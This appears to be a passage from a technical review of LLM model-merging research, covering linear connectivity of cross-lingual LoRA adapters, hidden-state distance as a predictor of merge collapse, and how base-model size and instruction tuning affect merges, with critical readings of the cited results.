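Another approach is to check whether two models are linearly connected, meaning that performance doesn't dip as the weights move in a straight line from one model to the other. The size of the dip is called the barrier. If the two models score 46% and 50%, a model halfway between them should score about 48%, so a score of 40% there would mean a barrier of at least eight points.

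In *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026) measured these paths between LoRA adapters trained on the same task in English and in a target language. They used 5,000 examples per language and three base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B), and tested every point on the path in the target language. They counted a pair as connected only if performance does not dip along the path and the English adapter matches the target-language one.

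Nearly all pairs were connected for natural language inference in nine languages and question answering in eight, with a few mild exceptions such as inference in Swahili. Because of the second condition, this mostly means that English training was already enough for these tasks, so merging can add little.

The researchers analysed only four maths pairs, and none was connected. They had planned to use nine languages with each base model, but left out any case where the target-language adapter did worse than the base model. This removed 23 of the 27 combinations, including all of Gemma's. In those cases, training on maths in the target language had lowered MGSM accuracy by 4 to 17 points.

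The remaining four were Bengali with Llama and Bengali, Swahili and Thai with Qwen. MGSM scoring programs are most likely to misread a correct answer in Bengali, so some of the apparent difference between adapters in those two cases may come from how they write numbers. The notation also suggests that the researchers averaged LoRA's two low-rank matrices separately, which could cause a dip on its own.

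Lee and colleagues then trained part of each English adapter on 500 maths problems in the target language. Training only the first third of the layers, or only the middle third, connected every pair except Swahili with Qwen. Training the last third helped least, which fits with how layer swapping takes more early layers than late ones from the target-language model. This helps locate the problem, but it can't solve it for an unseen pair because it needs labels for that pair.

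They also tried data that is easier to obtain, using plain text in the target language for the early layers and another 500 English maths problems for the middle layers. The English problems gave the best average result, and the table lists their result for each pair.

| | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Bengali | 46.0 | 45.6 | 11.0 | 10.4 |
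| Qwen, Bengali | 48.8 | 57.2 | 6.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen, Swahili | 22.8 | 21.6 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| Qwen, Thai | 69.6 | 66.8 | 7.4 | 3.6 |

Average accuracy rose by one point, but the whole gain came from Bengali with Qwen, and accuracy fell in the other three cases. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that the method is a practical way to extend an English model to a new language without data in that language.

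A lower barrier doesn't necessarily mean better results either. The barrier is calculated by comparing the path with a straight line between its two ends, so it can shrink because one end got worse. With the smaller Qwen3 1.7B, for which eight languages qualified, training the early layers on plain text reduced the average barrier from 2.9 points to 1.4, but also reduced accuracy from 36.7% to 27.6%.

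A more basic problem with using the method to predict merges is that measuring the path requires an adapter trained on the target pair, and a team that had one wouldn't need the merge. A team might be able to measure the path between the English maths and Swahili text adapters instead, but Lee and colleagues didn't test this or try any merge for an unseen pair.

### Tasks that don't merge well

A network's hidden states are the numbers it computes on the way to its answer. Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found that differences between models' hidden states predict which merges fail, while conflicts between their weight changes hardly do.

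They fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen2.5 and T5 families separately on each of eight language-understanding tasks, then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model. The table shows four of the eight tasks for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Accuracy (%) | Before merging | Averaging | Task arithmetic | TIES | SLERP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
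| Inference (MNLI) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 86.2 |
| Duplicate questions (QQP) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| Inference about pronouns (WNLI) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 21.1 |

Results vary far more between tasks than between methods. A statistical test across all the models found a very strong effect of task and no significant effect of method. The result for method is surprising, because DARE did much worse than the other methods on most of the base models and scored 0% on sentiment with this base model.

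The failures suggest that some of these models kept the skill but no longer used the answer format correctly. All the merges in the table scored exactly 63.2% on duplicate questions, as a model would if it gave the same answer every time. WNLI has only two possible answers, so a score of 20% means the merged model usually chose the wrong one, perhaps because it had learned from other tasks to use the labels the other way round.

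To find what predicts the damage, the researchers merged all 28 pairs of the Qwen2.5 3B models. For each pair, they ran both models on the same inputs, five from each task, and measured the distance between their last-layer hidden states. They also calculated four measures of conflict between the models' weight changes, including how often the signs disagree and how similar the directions are.

For every merging method except DARE, the distance between hidden states was significantly related to the loss of performance (p-values from 0.001 to 0.006). None of the weight measures was significantly related to it (p-values from 0.085 to 0.98). This raises doubts about methods such as TIES, which try to improve merges by removing sign conflicts in the weights.

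The evidence is weaker than those p-values suggest. The 28 pairs come from only eight models, so they aren't independent. WNLI, which was unusually distant from the other tasks and unusually damaged by merging, could account for much of the relationship. Weight conflict had no significant effect, but the sample is too small to rule one out.

However, the result held up in other groups of models. In three groups of eight published Mistral 7B adapters, the tasks whose hidden states were furthest from the rest also tended to lose the most. In one group, the worst task lost 70.8% of its score under TIES. Replacing it with a more compatible task, in two different ways, reduced the group's worst loss to 17.8% and 19.1%. Removing a task that had already failed would probably have helped anyway, so a better test would choose groups by their hidden states before merging.

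Cao and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, a merged model's hidden states can't be close to both. The best compromise is the midpoint, where the squared distance from each is Δ²/4. The proof assumes that every weighted average of the models being merged has a low training loss, which is odd because the theory is meant to explain why averages fail.

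This study covers only the constituents' own tasks. Hidden states could still help predict results on unseen pairs, because they take little compute to obtain and need no labels. If Swahili training moves the hidden states for maths problems far from those the maths layers were trained on, those layers may not work on them. But merging two models with identical hidden states would gain nothing, so the best distance for an unseen pair may not be the smallest.

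### Larger models and better base models

*What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* tests several predictors that a team can check without experiments. It merges two, four, six or eight fully fine-tuned PaLM-2 models at a time, with model sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. Half the models started from plain PaLM-2 and half from a version already tuned on a large collection of instructions. Each model learned one kind of task, such as summarisation or sentiment analysis.

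The table shows results for task arithmetic with eight constituent models. On trained tasks, a score of 1 means the merged model performs as well as the specialised model for that task. On unseen tasks, such as working out what a pronoun refers to, it means the merged model performs as well as the base model.

| Base model | Trained tasks, merged | Unseen tasks, merged | Unseen tasks, joint training |
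|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 1B | 0.39 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Plain, 8B | 0.42 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Plain, 24B | 0.46 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Plain, 64B | 0.67 | 1.35 | 1.72 |
| Instruction-tuned, 1B | 0.86 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Instruction-tuned, 8B | 0.88 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Instruction-tuned, 24B | 0.92 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64B | 0.93 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

Starting from an instruction-tuned model mattered more than model size. The smallest merge that started from an instruction-tuned model kept 86% of the specialised models' performance, while the largest merge without instruction tuning kept 67%.

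Merging beat joint training on unseen tasks in only one of the eight rows and tied in another, a much narrower advantage than the abstract suggests by presenting it as a notable finding. With plain PaLM-2, joint training was far ahead at every size above 1B. The scores are also relative to each base model, so the large gains for plain models partly reflect how badly those models did before fine-tuning.

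With the largest instruction-tuned model, increasing the number of constituents from two to eight steadily raised the score on unseen tasks from 1.00 to 1.09 but lowered the score on trained tasks from 1.00 to 0.93. With the 8B version, the score on unseen tasks fell from 1.06 to 1.03.

In *MergeBench*, He, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in newer open models. They fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on five skills: maths, coding, safety, instruction following and multilingual understanding. The best of eight merging methods kept about 80% of the specialised models' performance with plain base models of two or three billion weights, and over 90% with bases that had eight or nine billion weights or were instruction-tuned. They suggest that instruction tuning helps because the models being merged share more of their training and end up closer together.

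Jointly trained models were generally better at the five skills, but the merged models retained more of the base model's knowledge of other subjects. The methods that retained the most kept the weights close to the base model's, either by using a small scaling factor or by changing only a few weights. This supports the suspicion that some of merging's advantage over joint training in Tam and colleagues' image experiment came from changing the model less.

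These gains came from models that the researchers had trained specifically for merging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* instead uses 12 published models for each of four Llama and Qwen3 base models, and tests the merges on 16 general benchmarks. It doesn't separate trained from unseen tasks, so it measures whether merging improves a model overall.

Most of the published models were worse than their base models, by about one point on average. Merging all 12 with task arithmetic beat the base model by about one point. TIES gained almost nothing, and two newer methods that rearrange the main directions of the weight changes lost 2.4 and 5.4 points on average. Those two methods also moved the weights furthest from the base model.

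The study also reports that merges often beat the best published model, but this comparison is inconsistent with its own results. For Qwen3 4B, 75% of the individual models scored higher than the supposed best one, so the merges must have been compared with a model that wasn't the best. The gain over the base model is therefore more reliable.

This evidence favours a large, instruction-tuned base model and constituents trained for merging. But none of the three studies tests an unseen pair of task and language, so it is unclear whether the same choices help there. The *MergeBench* models, all of which He and colleagues have published, could be used to test this. One set was trained on maths problems in English and another on general instructions in 65 languages, but the benchmark tests maths only in English. Running the existing merges on MGSM would show whether they can do maths in other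 languages.
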